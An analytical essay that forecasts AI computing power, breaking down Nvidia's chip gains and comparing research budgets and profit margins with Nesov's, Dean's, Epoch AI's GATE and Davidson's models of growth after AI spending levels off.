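The B200's peak 8-bit speed is 2.53 times the H100's, mostly because Nvidia put two dies in each package instead of one. The dies in both chips are close to the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once. By Nvidia's specifications, the H100 has 80 billion transistors, the tiny switches that do the arithmetic, and the B200 has 208 billion, or 104 billion per die. Rubin, which had shipped by November 2026 according to Nvidia, also has two large dies but 336 billion transistors in total.

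These counts divide the gain in 8-bit speed into three factors:

| | H100 to B200 | B200 to Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Number of dies | 2.0× | 1.0× |
| Transistors per die | 1.30× | 1.62× |
| 8-bit speed per transistor | 0.97× | 2.17× |
| Total gain in 8-bit speed | 2.53× | 3.5× |
| For comparison: 16-bit speed | 2.53× | 1.6× |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.4× | 2.75× |
| Bandwidth of links to other chips | 2.0× | 2.0× |

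The second die accounts for 75% of Blackwell's gain and the extra transistors on each die for 28%, while a slight drop in speed per transistor subtracts 3%. None of Rubin's gain came from additional dies. Higher speed per transistor accounts for 62% of it and extra transistors for 38%.

Rubin's gain per transistor seems to come mainly from calculating with shorter numbers. In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin is only 1.6 times as fast as the B200, which is what its additional transistors alone would provide. Nvidia gave more of the chip to 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. Halving the length of two numbers cuts the circuitry needed to multiply them to roughly a quarter, because each digit of one must be combined with each digit of the other.

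Nvidia can add more dies again, and in 2025 it announced a version of Rubin with four. But a four-die chip needs about twice as much silicon as a two-die one, so adding dies doesn't improve performance per area.

Shorter numbers improve performance per area, but designers are running out of bits to remove. Nvidia's data center chips went from 16 bits to 8 with Hopper and to 4 with Blackwell. Two more halvings would leave a single bit, and models lose accuracy well before that. Designers could still speed up 4-bit arithmetic by giving it more of the chip's area, as Nvidia did with 8-bit arithmetic in Rubin, until little is left for anything else.

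Memory and networking, which matter most for inference, have more room to improve. But the extra memory, cables and switches cost money, so performance per dollar rises less than performance per chip.

### Why density matters more than design

Dean splits his forecast of 1.35× yearly growth in performance per area into about 1.25× from denser transistors and about 1.1× from better chip design, with the number format held constant. The two factors are rounded, so they multiply to 1.375× rather than 1.35×. Density accounts for about 70% of the growth.

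Nvidia's transistor counts fit the estimate for density. The largest die in each generation has stayed at roughly 800 square millimeters since 2017, so transistors per die are a fair measure:

| Chip | Year | Transistors per die |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 21 billion |
| A100 | 2020 | 54 billion |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 billion |
| B200 | 2024 | 104 billion |
| Rubin | 2026 | 168 billion |

The number of transistors per die grew eightfold in nine years, or 1.26× a year. It grew about 1.31× a year up to the H100 and 1.20× a year after that. The Rubin figure may include some transistors on smaller dies in the same package. If so, the slowdown was sharper.

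This limits what chip designers can do alone. If Nvidia's engineers doubled the pace of design progress, from 1.1× to 1.21× a year, performance per area would grow about 1.51× a year instead of 1.375×. Most of the remaining progress depends on research at TSMC and its equipment suppliers, especially ASML.

### Research budgets have grown more slowly than sales

Nvidia's spending on research and development has more than doubled in two years, but its revenue has tripled. Nvidia's filing for July 2025 and the one for July 2026 (Nvidia, 2026) give these figures:

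| Half-year ending in July | Revenue | Research and development | Research as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $56.1 billion | $5.8 billion | 10.4% |
| 2025 | $90.8 billion | $8.3 billion | 9.1% |
| 2026 | $177.8 billion | $13.4 billion | 7.5% |

Nvidia's research spending followed its revenue closely. On a logarithmic scale, it grew 74% as fast as revenue in the first year and 71% as fast in the second. In the latest quarter, revenue rose 103% and operating expenses, which are mostly research, rose 57%. Visible Alpha (2026) reports that Nvidia expects revenue to grow about 70% in its 2028 financial year, which begins in early 2027. If the same relationship held, research spending would grow by a little under 50% that year.

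Annual reports for 2024 show that research spending also grew more slowly than revenue at AMD and TSMC. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, raised research spending 10% to $6.5 billion while its revenue grew 14%. TSMC raised its research spending 12% in Taiwan dollars, to the equivalent of $6.4 billion, while its revenue grew 34%. Broadcom spent $9.3 billion on research, but much of that went to software after it bought VMware, so the growth in its total is a poor measure of chip research.

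Nvidia's budget also pays for much besides chip design. Its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* lists open AI models and software for autonomous vehicles among the research that its rented data centers support. The commentary attributes the rise in operating expenses to computing infrastructure as well as employee pay. Nvidia also buys some research from outside. Its cash flow statement for the first half of the financial year shows $2.9 billion paid to Groq, a designer of inference chips whose technology Nvidia licensed in December 2025.

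Nvidia's research budget grew 2.3-fold over two years, about as much as performance per dollar would grow in that time on the trend of 1.49× a year. The match is probably a coincidence. If each researcher remained equally productive, the larger budget would make chips improve 2.3 times as fast, but the density of Nvidia's dies has grown more slowly since 2022.

### Could flat chip sales stall chip progress?

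Forecasts for a spending plateau usually assume that chips keep improving at their usual pace. But if research budgets follow sales, a plateau could slow both sources of growth:

1. Keeping up the pace of chip improvement takes more research every year.
2. Companies pay for that research from chip sales, and AI chips make up a growing share of those sales.
3. If buyers stop raising their spending on AI chips, research budgets stop growing too.
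4. Chip improvement then slows sharply, perhaps almost to zero.

Nvidia could easily keep raising its research budget for several years without higher sales. In the quarter to July 2026, it made $72.1 billion of gross profit, spent $7.1 billion on research and returned nearly $26 billion to shareholders. At a 75% gross margin, sales could fall 88% before gross profit stopped covering operating expenses.

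A real slump would leave Nvidia with less money than that calculation suggests, because it has promised to buy parts years in advance. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion in July to $390 billion in October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). It has also guaranteed up to $108.5 billion of obligations for data centers that its customers will use. Companies also set research budgets by the sales they expect, so managers who foresee a flat market may stop raising those budgets even when they have plenty of cash.

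The fourth step depends on how quickly progress slows when research stops growing. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, provide the best evidence. They studied Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers and divided it by the average income of highly educated workers. The result is the number of researchers that the money could hire. They then calculated:

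- research productivity = growth rate of transistor numbers ÷ number of researchers

Transistor numbers grew roughly 35% a year between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. If productivity had stayed constant, a fixed number of researchers could have kept up that growth forever.

The size of the fall depends on which research counts. The last two columns below apply each of Bloom and colleagues' rates to performance per area, starting at 1.35× a year and holding the number of researchers constant:

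| Research counted | Fall in productivity, 1971–2014 | Time to halve | Growth after 5 years | Growth after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the semiconductor part of each company's research | 8-fold | 14.5 years | 1.27× | 1.20× |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 10.3 years | 1.24× | 1.16× |
| Broad count, with less weight on conglomerates | 26-fold | 9.1 years | 1.23× | 1.15× |
| Intel alone | 347-fold | 5.1 years | 1.16× | 1.08× |

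Even in the Intel case, a flat research effort slows chip progress over years but doesn't stop it. That row is the least reliable, because Intel was a young company with only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, and much of the later increase in its research spending came from Intel growing into a large company.

A flat dollar budget would cause a faster slowdown than one that keeps the number of researchers constant. If researchers' pay rose 4% a year, the same budget would pay for 4% fewer researchers each year. On the main estimate, the growth rate would then halve in about six and a half years instead of ten.

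### Objections to the research-productivity estimate

Critics question whether we should expect chips to improve exponentially. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, making chips about 32 million times as dense. Doubling density now means adding far more transistors than it did in 1971, so the need for more people is unsurprising.

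The objection is fair, but it is mostly about the word "harder". If each researcher had kept adding a fixed number of transistors per chip, the industry would have needed about three million times as many researchers by 2014 to maintain the two-year doubling, but it needed only 18 times as many. Better tools and knowledge made up for almost all of the difference, which is why flat budgets imply a gradual slowdown.

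In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy considers whether the study measures the wrong output, since semiconductor research also aims at lower power use, better reliability and new kinds of chip. But research productivity would have stayed constant only if the share of research devoted to transistor density had fallen from 100% to about 5%, and Clancy doubts it fell that far. The objection is stronger for AI chips, because much of their recent progress came from number formats, memory and networking, which transistor counts don't measure.

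Other evidence suggests that the main estimate is too optimistic, because it assumes that Moore's law continued at full speed. *Measuring Moore's Law* finds that price declines slowed for memory, Intel processors and chips made by contract manufacturers such as TSMC. Soft Machines' *Eroom's law strikes again* argues that falling research productivity must explain a large part of the slowdown in computing power growth. If output slowed while research effort kept rising, productivity fell more than 18-fold.

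### Delayed returns and demand from phones

Research spending takes years to affect the chips on sale. A new TSMC process takes five to seven years to reach high-volume production, so most of TSMC's research spending since 2023 has yet to affect finished products. If budgets leveled off in 2028, chips would keep benefiting from the earlier increases into the early 2030s.

The delay could also allow chip progress to speed up. If industry-wide research effort doubled in two years while productivity fell at its historical rate, the formula predicts that growth in performance per area would rise from 1.35× to about 1.7× a year. Better chips could in this way come to contribute more to compute growth than buying more chips, even if purchases didn't slow down.

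But research effort across the industry probably hasn't doubled. Nvidia's research budget has, but TSMC's research matters more for density, and its budget grew much more slowly in 2024. Bloom and colleagues also warn that doubling research quickly may produce less than twice as many ideas, because teams duplicate one another's work and companies have to hire less talented people. Since research budgets follow sales, a surge in research would usually come when spending on chips was also growing quickly, making it harder for better chips to contribute more to compute growth than higher spending does.

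Makers of phones and PCs also pay for denser transistors. Apple and other phone companies were the first large customers for several of TSMC's processes. They need new processes whether or not AI spending grows, so their purchases would support TSMC's research if AI spending plateaued. But this support is weakening as AI accounts for more of TSMC's revenue. Phone sales also do little to pay for AI-specific work such as very large packages and links between chips.

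So if chip purchases plateaued, chip progress would probably slow several years later. Total compute would therefore grow more slowly than in forecasts based on a constant rate of hardware improvement, even though better chips would supply nearly all of the growth.

### How much lower profit margins could save

Performance per dollar can also rise because chip companies accept less profit. In-house chips show how much difference that could make. In the last quarter of 2025, Epoch AI estimates, these chips offered the following performance per dollar:

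| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Price used |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v6e | 5.9 | Near procurement cost |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.4 | Near procurement cost |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.3 | Market price |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.8 | Market price |

The procurement cost leaves out what Google and Amazon spend on designing the chips and what they earn by renting them out.

The gap disappears if Nvidia's chip is priced similarly. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia had production costs of $24.1 billion and operating expenses of $8.4 billion, on revenue of $96.2 billion, so it could have charged about a third as much and broken even. At a third of its market price, the GB300 would score almost 7, higher than either in-house chip. If Nvidia earns the same margin on its AI chips as on its other products, most of the advantage of TPUs and Trainium probably comes from how Epoch AI prices them.

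Dean expects performance per dollar to rise up to fourfold as Nvidia's margin disappears. A company with a 75% gross margin charges four times its production cost, so a fourfold gain is the most it could offer by cutting its price to cost. The gain applies only to the chips, though, and a data center also needs buildings, power equipment and hardware from other suppliers.

SemiAnalysis has put Nvidia's part of a gigawatt of capacity at $22 billion, out of about $34 billion for all computing equipment. Buildings and power bring the total to roughly $50 billion, well above the $38 billion that Epoch AI assumes by default. On those figures, lower margins would have the following effects:

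| Nvidia's gross margin | Paid to Nvidia per gigawatt | Total cost per gigawatt | Saving | Gain in computing power per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (today) | $22.0 billion | $50.0 billion | | |
| 60% | $13.8 billion | $41.8 billion | 17% | 1.20× |
| 50% | $11.0 billion | $39.0 billion | 22% | 1.28× |
| 26% (Nvidia breaks even) | $7.4 billion | $35.4 billion | 29% | 1.41× |
| 0% | $5.5 billion | $33.5 billion | 33% | 1.49× |

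A 50% margin would still be healthy for a chip company, and lowering margins to that level would help buyers about as much as one year of progress at the rate of 1.3× a year that Pilz and colleagues found for supercomputers.

The saving could be larger at future sites. Nvidia has guaranteed the construction of about 4.25 GW at a campus in Ohio and expects revenue of $150–200 billion from each generation of equipment there, or $35–47 billion per gigawatt. If other costs stayed at $28 billion per gigawatt, a 50% margin would save about 30% of the total. But the revenue may also cover a planned 3.8 GW expansion, which would lower Nvidia's part to $19–25 billion per gigawatt, close to the SemiAnalysis figure.

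Buyers get this gain only once because a margin can't keep falling indefinitely. If competition cut Nvidia's margin from 75% to 50% over five years, chip prices would halve, which would add about 15% a year to performance per dollar. Combined with normal chip progress of 1.49× a year, performance per dollar would grow 1.71× a year, slightly faster than spending grows now. Better chips would then appear to contribute more to compute growth than higher spending. After the fifth year, growth in performance per dollar would return to 1.49× a year unless the margin kept falling.

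While factories are full, a lower margin saves buyers money but doesn't get them more chips. They could buy more only once factories had spare capacity, or if they used the savings to pay for new factories.

So far, competition has not reduced Nvidia's margin much. It was 72.4% in the quarter to July 2025, 75.0% a year later and 74.8% in the quarter after that. The average for the financial year ending in January 2026 was lower, at 71.1% (Nvidia, 2026), partly because of a $4.5 billion charge on the restricted H20 chip.

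Nvidia expects a gross margin of 71–72% for the quarter ending in January 2027, according to secwatch.observer. The drop from about 75% could come from higher production costs rather than lower chip prices. If prices stayed the same, the cost of producing $100 worth of products would have risen from about $25 to $28.50. That is plausible because the July increase in Nvidia's supply commitments was mainly for memory, which has become much more expensive.

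Google and Broadcom have begun selling TPUs to outside customers, which may increase competition. These customers will probably pay well above procurement cost, so they are unlikely to get the TPU v6e's sixfold advantage over the H100. The sales could still force Nvidia to lower its prices once chips are plentiful enough for buyers to choose between them.

Nvidia could still fund its research with lower margins. If it had sold the same number of chips at a 50% gross margin in the quarter to July, its revenue would have been $48 billion and its gross profit $24 billion, almost three times its operating expenses. At a 26% margin, however, it could not raise its research budget without borrowing or cutting other costs.

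### What AI has contributed to chip design

Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by converting research spending into the number of people it could hire. If AI systems do some of the engineers' work for less, the same budget buys more effort than that calculation implies, and research effort could grow even while the budget stays flat.

In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and test programs, had found unnecessary bits to remove from a circuit for matrix multiplication. Google included the change in an upcoming TPU. The improvement was small, and Google's existing design software later found it independently. AlphaEvolve also sped up an important part of the training software for Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut their total training time by 1%.

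Since 2020, Google has used another system, AlphaChip, to arrange blocks of circuitry on its TPUs. In the sixth generation, it placed 25 blocks and made the wiring 6.2% shorter than in human designers' layouts. Shorter wiring saves power and time, but 6% is small compared with the two- or threefold gain that buyers expect from a new generation.

In 2026, Nvidia's finance chief named computing infrastructure as a reason for the company's higher operating expenses. Nvidia uses this infrastructure to engineer and test chips, among other things. The accounts don't separate spending on AI tools from spending on ordinary simulation or on training Nvidia's own models, so they show that chip research needs more computing power but not that AI has made it more productive.

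AI may help more by shortening schedules. Suppose a new generation takes 24 months, half for design and half for manufacturing, testing and increasing production. If AI halved the design time, a generation would take 18 months. At 2.5× per generation, performance per chip would grow 1.84× a year instead of 1.58×. But designers can't get denser transistors until TSMC's next process is ready. Until then, more frequent chips would each bring a smaller gain, and AI would mainly speed up the part of progress that comes from design, which Dean puts at only 1.1× a year.

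### Physical limits and the next manufacturing processes

TSMC's plans suggest that density will improve more slowly than the 1.25× a year in Dean's estimate. At its 2025 technology events, TSMC said N2 would fit at least 15% more transistors into a given area than N3, for a typical mix of circuits. It expected A14, due to enter production in 2028, to fit about 20% more than N2. Together, the two steps would increase density about 1.38×. If an A14 accelerator followed Rubin by three to four years, density would grow about 1.1× a year.

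TSMC's figures may understate the gain for AI chips, because logic, the circuits that calculate, takes up more of their area than it does on most chips. Logic has kept shrinking faster than on-chip memory, whose cells are about the same size in the main version of N3 as in N5. Rubin's gain was 1.62×, compared with the roughly 1.3× TSMC advertised for a typical chip moving from N5 to N3. But even for logic alone, TSMC expected A14 to be only about 23% denser than N2.

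Designers can respond by stacking dies, which puts more transistors in the same package. Stacking uses as much silicon per transistor, and the heat from the lower dies has to escape through the upper ones. It can shorten connections and save power, but it doesn't replace denser transistors when wafers are scarce.

Energy use is the other constraint. TSMC advertises power savings of up to 30% at the same speed for both N2 and A14. If such a step takes three years, manufacturing alone improves performance per watt by about 1.13× a year, while Pilz and colleagues found an improvement of 1.34× a year for leading supercomputers. Most of the difference has come from shorter number formats and better design, but the gains from shorter formats will soon end.

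Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that processors built with today's type of transistor could become roughly 200 times as energy-efficient as they were then. If efficiency improved 1.34× a year, chips would reach that limit in about 18 years. Slower gains from new manufacturing processes are likely to hold back chip progress well before then.

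## Forecasts for the years after spending levels off

Slower chip progress would matter most if budgets stopped rising, because all growth in the computing power companies buy would then have to come from better hardware. *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) calculates how slow that growth would be. Two economic models, one from Epoch AI and one from the researcher Tom Davidson, describe the opposite case, in which AI becomes so valuable that investment keeps growing.

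### Nesov's arithmetic

Nesov compared the machines that train leading models, using their 16-bit speed:

| Year | Training system | H100-equivalents | Cost | Operations in one training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s (GPT-4) | 7,200 | | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 100,000 | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips (OpenAI's Abilene site) | 1.1 million | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10²⁷ |
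| 2028 | If the trend continues | 15 million | $140 billion | 5 × 10²⁸ |

The argument has four steps:

1. Computing power grows about 160-fold from 2022 to 2026, or 3.55× a year.
2. The cost of a system grows 2.35× a year, which leads to $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030.
3. Nesov thought $140 billion was "borderline plausible", but that nobody would pay $770 billion unless AI had become far more capable and profitable by then.
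4. If budgets stop rising, growth falls to the rate at which performance per dollar improves, about 1.4× a year after inflation.

From 2022 to 2028, the trend increases computing power about 2,000-fold. The time needed to repeat that increase follows from a logarithm:

- years needed = log(total increase) ÷ log(growth per year)

If compute grows 3.55-fold a year, a 2,000-fold increase takes six years (ln 2,000 / ln 3.55). At 1.4-fold a year, it takes 22.6 years (ln 2,000 / ln 1.4), which is how Nesov arrived at about 2050.

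This is a crossover caused entirely by slower buying. At Nesov's rates, better hardware supplies about 29% of the growth before the plateau and all of it afterwards, although chips improve no faster than before. The date depends heavily on the rate of growth that remains:

| Growth per year after 2028 | Years to grow another 2,000-fold | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 42 | 2070 |
| 1.3× | 29 | 2057 |
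| 1.4× (Nesov) | 23 | About 2050 |
| 1.49× (Epoch AI's current estimate for performance per dollar) | 19 | 2047 |
| 2.0× | 11 | 2039 |

Nesov's estimate for 2026 was accurate, since Colossus 2 matched it in computing power and hardware cost by June. The figure for 2028 looks too high for a single site. Epoch AI projects that the largest sites will pass 3 million H100-equivalents around the start of that year, but Nesov's trend would require more than 7 million. In the comments on the post, Nesov also doubted that one company would have a 5-gigawatt site in 2028, and thought 2 gigawatts more likely, with the larger sites following between 2029 and 2031. Growth at single sites may therefore slow before developers run out of money, although they can train across several sites.

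### Dean's answer from the supply side

Romeo Dean, who wrote the compute forecast for *AI 2027*, replied to Nesov's post by breaking the same growth into factors based on chip area. For the next three years, he used that forecast's annual rates of 1.35× for performance per area and 1.65× for AI chip production, and he expected the share of the world's chips in one training run to grow 1.5× a year. Multiplied together, these rates give about 3.3× a year, close to Nesov's 3.55×.

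Dean expected the share to stop rising after that. With investment slowing, he thought production would grow about 1.3× a year and performance per area about 1.2×, for a total of 1.56×. Even if production grew only 1.2×, performance per area would have to grow less than 1.17× a year for the total to fall to Nesov's 1.4×. Dean thought that was too pessimistic.

Falling profit margins might explain some of the difference, but Nesov calculated that removing chip companies' margins would save at most about 60% of a system's cost, bringing the second 2,000-fold increase forward by less than three years. If margins fell before 2029, the extra growth would come during the boom and make the later slowdown look sharper.

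Nesov accepted that budgets would probably not stay flat for two decades, and used the dot-com bubble to estimate how much they might rise. The largest telecoms projects of around 2000 cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars. Twenty-five years later, the largest technology companies could each afford about $80 billion a year in capital spending, three to four times as much. If one of the biggest AI companies of 2050 spent three times $140 billion a year and put two years' spending into one system, that system would cost $840 billion. This is six times the cost of the 2028 system, and hardware improving at 1.4× a year would take a little over five years to provide the same gain. Nesov therefore moved the date from 2050 to 2045.

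The dot-com comparison depends on the year chosen. Amazon alone plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, 8 to 12 times the cost of the old telecoms projects. But 2026 is a boom year, so it may be a poor guide to what companies can afford in normal times.

Dean agreed that 2045 sounded reasonable, since growth of 1.56× a year produces a 2,000-fold increase in 17 years. The two forecasts now had almost the same total, but they give opposite answers about what drives it:

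| | Growth from buying more | Growth from better hardware | Total growth | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, by chip area | 1.3× | 1.2× | 1.56× | 41% |
| Nesov, by dollars | 1.1× | 1.4× | 1.54× | 78% |

Both can be right only if the price per unit of chip area falls about 15% a year, so that buyers get 1.3 times as much area each year for 1.1 times as much money. Dean expected a smaller fall of around 9%, from lower margins at Nvidia and cheaper manufacturing. Nesov doubted that chip area would get cheaper at all, because wafers are becoming more complicated to make, and suggested that the other parts of a data center might get cheaper instead.

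The recent rise in TSMC's wafer prices supports Nesov on this point. If the price of silicon stayed flat, performance per area grew 1.2× a year as Dean expects, and nothing else in the data center became cheaper, performance per dollar would also grow only 1.2× a year. With budgets rising 1.1× a year, compute would grow 1.32× a year, and the second 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2055. So the agreement on 2045 depends on both Dean's optimism about production and Nesov's optimism about performance per dollar.

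Dean and Nesov also disagreed about how the slowdown would unfold. Dean's figures are long-run averages, while Nesov expected a contraction in the early 2030s, with bankruptcies among AI companies, followed by faster growth from a lower level. Nesov also saw little connection between the world's chip production and what one company can afford, but Dean thought supply and demand affected costs throughout the supply chain.

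Neither Dean nor Nesov presented the slowdown as the most likely future. Dean's estimates assume that, before 2045, nobody builds AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work. Nesov said he did not particularly expect the slowdown but could not confidently rule it out.

### What happens to the installed stock

Nesov's 1.4× applies to new systems, while growth in the world's installed stock would slow more gradually.

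Suppose additions have been growing 2.5× a year for a long time and reach 100 units in the last year of rising spending. The previous years contributed 40, 16, 6.4 and so on, so the installed stock is 100 ÷ (1 − 1/2.5), or 167 units. Spending then stays flat while performance per dollar improves 1.4× a year:

| Year of flat spending | Additions | Stock, if no chips retire | Growth in stock | Growth if chips retire after five years | Growth if 30% of the stock retires each year |
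|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 307 | 1.84× | 1.83× | 1.71× |
| 2 | 196 | 503 | 1.64× | 1.63× | 1.53× |
| 3 | 274 | 777 | 1.55× | 1.53× | 1.46× |
| 5 | 538 | 1,699 | 1.46× | 1.40× | 1.41× |

After three years, the world would have almost five times as much AI computing power as when spending stopped growing. The 30% rate in the last column comes from Epoch AI's economic model and is based on GPU failures in the Titan supercomputer.

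Better chips also take longer to become the main source of growth in the stock, accounting for more than half of it only from the fourth year. If chips stopped improving as well, the stock would still grow 1.60× in the first year because companies kept buying 100 units. That is more than three quarters of the 1.84× growth on a logarithmic scale. The supply available to AI users would therefore keep growing fast for several more years, even though chip companies' sales would stagnate immediately.

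### GATE and the returns from automation

The slowdown Nesov forecasts depends on AI not becoming a transformative commercial success. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the world economy, assumes that AI can eventually do all human work. In the model, more computing power lets AI take over more tasks, which raises economic output, and some of the extra output pays for more computing power.

Each year, a single imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI hardware, hardware research and software research to maximize the long-run value of consumption. The planner knows in advance how much computing power full automation requires, so investment doesn't have to wait for revenue.

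*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The figure is so high because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI would capture much of that after full automation, so spending trillions to bring automation forward by even a short time can pay off.

Potlogea and Ho tested whether more realistic investors would spend much less. Assuming that developers captured only part of the benefits of their research barely changed investment in the first year. Adding a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks lowered total investment to about 15% of world output. They also thought it extremely unlikely that the world economy would grow 23% in 2027, as the model predicted, and Epoch AI doesn't treat the model's results as its own forecasts.

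There are no chip prices in *GATE*. Instead, hardware becomes more expensive when the planner tries to expand the stock quickly. With the default settings, the average cost compared with the normal price is:

- cost multiple = ((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) ÷ 8x

Here x is the computing power added in a year divided by the existing stock. Increasing the stock by a quarter in a year costs about twice the normal price, and doubling it costs ten times as much as normal.

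This is much harsher than what happened in 2025, when the world's stock tripled and performance per dollar still improved. The formula may become more realistic once AI has used up TSMC's spare capacity and growth depends on new factories.

In the model, most of the planner's $25 trillion wouldn't buy additional chips. Hardware investment starts at $200 billion a year, and spending 125 times that, all on hardware, would add only about four times as much computing power in the first year. Measured performance per dollar would therefore fall sharply, even though the chips were the same.

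With the default settings, doubling the research budget makes hardware progress about 10% faster, while each doubling of performance per dollar makes further progress about 5% slower. Progress also slows as chips approach a physical limit, set at 100,000 times the performance per dollar of 2025.

Under these settings, it would be very expensive to make hardware improve fast enough to contribute more to compute growth than spending does. Raising growth in performance per dollar from 1.49× to 1.68×, the rate at which spending has been growing, would require research budgets about six and a half times as large. The planner can afford that, but a chip industry whose sales had stopped growing almost certainly could not.

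### Davidson's model and faster hardware research

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, also modeled AI taking over more work as training runs grew. Davidson set the growth of investment directly instead of letting a planner choose it. The world "wakes up" when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. Several changes follow:

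- **Chip spending:** Worldwide spending doubles about every three years, or 1.26× a year. Davidson based this on chip companies' past revenue growth, the time needed to build factories, and how quickly countries expanded munitions production in wartime.
- **Training runs:** The largest run uses a rapidly growing share of the world's chips until it reaches a cap. Total spending on one run can eventually reach about 1% of world GDP.
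- **Hardware research:** Research spending grows about 17% a year.

This forecast assumes that chip prices don't rise when buyers compete for scarce supply, and that performance per dollar depends only on research. Each doubling of cumulative research spending produces about five doublings of performance per dollar, a far more optimistic return than in *GATE*. But cumulative spending is much larger than one year's budget, so its growth rate rises gradually and takes about eight years to pass 10%. At that point, performance per dollar would improve about 1.65× a year, still slightly below the recent growth of spending.

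In Davidson's best-guess scenario, AI takes about 12 years to go from readily automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them if humans do all the research. This falls to about five years when AI also contributes to research and economic growth. Across 10,000 simulations with different assumptions, the median time was three years, and the median date for full automation was 2043.

The same simulations show how quickly hardware might improve:

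| Years before AI can automate all cognitive tasks | Time for performance per dollar to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years | 1.25× |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 1.29× |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.8× |
| 1 | 0.3 years | About 10× |

Better hardware would probably overtake higher spending as the main source of compute growth between five and two years before full automation, after allowing for faster economic growth to raise chip budgets. This crossover would come from faster chip improvement, and total compute growth would speed up, unlike in Nesov's forecast. The last rows of the table are the least believable, because new chips need factories and the model leaves out many delays in developing and using AI.

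The result depends most on how much computing power AI needs to automate all work and on how much less it needs to automate the first 20%. Investment matters less, and Davidson acknowledged that the model doesn't explain why anyone would choose to invest at the assumed rates.

### What flat research would do to Nesov's forecast

Both models can also test Nesov's assumption that performance per dollar keeps growing 1.4× a year. The table shows what would happen if a long plateau in AI spending kept research budgets constant for ten years and AI did not help with the research. The third row uses Bloom and colleagues' estimate of how quickly research productivity falls, and it measures performance per area instead of per dollar.

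| | Growth per year at the start | Growth per year after ten years | Total improvement in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov's constant rate | 1.40× | 1.40× | 29× |
| *GATE*'s default settings | 1.32× | 1.20× | Almost 10× |
| Bloom and colleagues' main estimate | 1.35× | 1.16× | About 9× |
| Davidson's estimate of research returns | 1.28× | 1.18× | About 8× |

The three research-based estimates are close, even though they measure the returns to research in very different ways. All three imply that Nesov's forecast is too optimistic if research budgets stay flat. With the *GATE* settings, another 2,000-fold improvement from hardware alone would take more than 60 years.

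Demand from phone and PC makers will probably keep research budgets from staying flat for that long, but given these calculations, 1.4× is hard to treat as a safe minimum. That figure is the long-run trend from a period when research spending was rising.

### Spending and revenue in 2026

Spending has not leveled off yet. Fitzgerald found that capital spending at Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft rose 84% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and 22% from the previous quarter. Worldwide AI investment in 2026 is about $1 trillion, which is only around 1% of world GDP. *GATE* (2025), the post that introduced Epoch AI's model of the same name, describes investment of more than 10% of world GDP before AI produces much value, and the model's planner chose 24% for 2025. If actual spending grew 70% a year, it would reach 10% of world GDP in about 2031.

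Potlogea and Ho could not fully explain why investors spend so much less than the model's planner would. They suggested future regulation, the cost of automating physical work and caution as possible reasons, and concluded that the world may be investing too little. A simpler explanation is that companies have to raise the money from lenders and shareholders, who can't count on receiving the benefits of full automation. The model is more useful for arguing against a fixed ceiling on spending, such as 2% of GDP, than for predicting next year's budgets.

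Davidson, by contrast, expected too little investment. Spending on accelerators grew fivefold between 2023 and 2025, while his growth rate for after the world "wakes up" would have raised it only about 1.6× in two years. By his conversion, automating 6% of cognitive tasks is worth roughly $3 trillion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic have combined revenue of about $120 billion a year, based on Anthropic's third quarter and OpenAI's latest annualized figure. Revenue understates what AI could do if every company adopted it, but investors clearly didn't wait for anything close to $3 trillion.

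Davidson's assumption of 17% annual growth in hardware research spending may be too high. Nvidia's annualized research budget rose by about $15 billion between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026. If the whole industry spends about $100 billion a year on research, as *GATE* assumes, Nvidia alone added around 7% a year to the total. Other companies have also raised their budgets, but there is no clear sign yet that the total is growing by 17% a year, and even growth that fast would take years to affect chips.

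Revenue growth has also weakened one part of Nesov's argument. In 2025, Nesov assumed that a company could earn about $100 billion a year from a mildly useful product that reached the whole world. Anthropic's revenue had already reached an annual rate of $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and another quarter of 47% growth would bring it to $100 billion. A $140 billion training system that lasts five years costs $28 billion a year before power and interest, so a single successful developer could probably afford one in 2028.

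The $770 billion system no longer looks impossible either. It would cost $154 billion a year over five years. If Anthropic kept spending 58% of its revenue on computing power, it would need about $265 billion in annual revenue, four times its recent level. If revenue grew about 50% a year, it would reach that level by early 2030, even if AI had not automated most human work by then. But this assumes the company needs no other computing power, and a competitor with better chips could force it to replace the system after two years instead of five.

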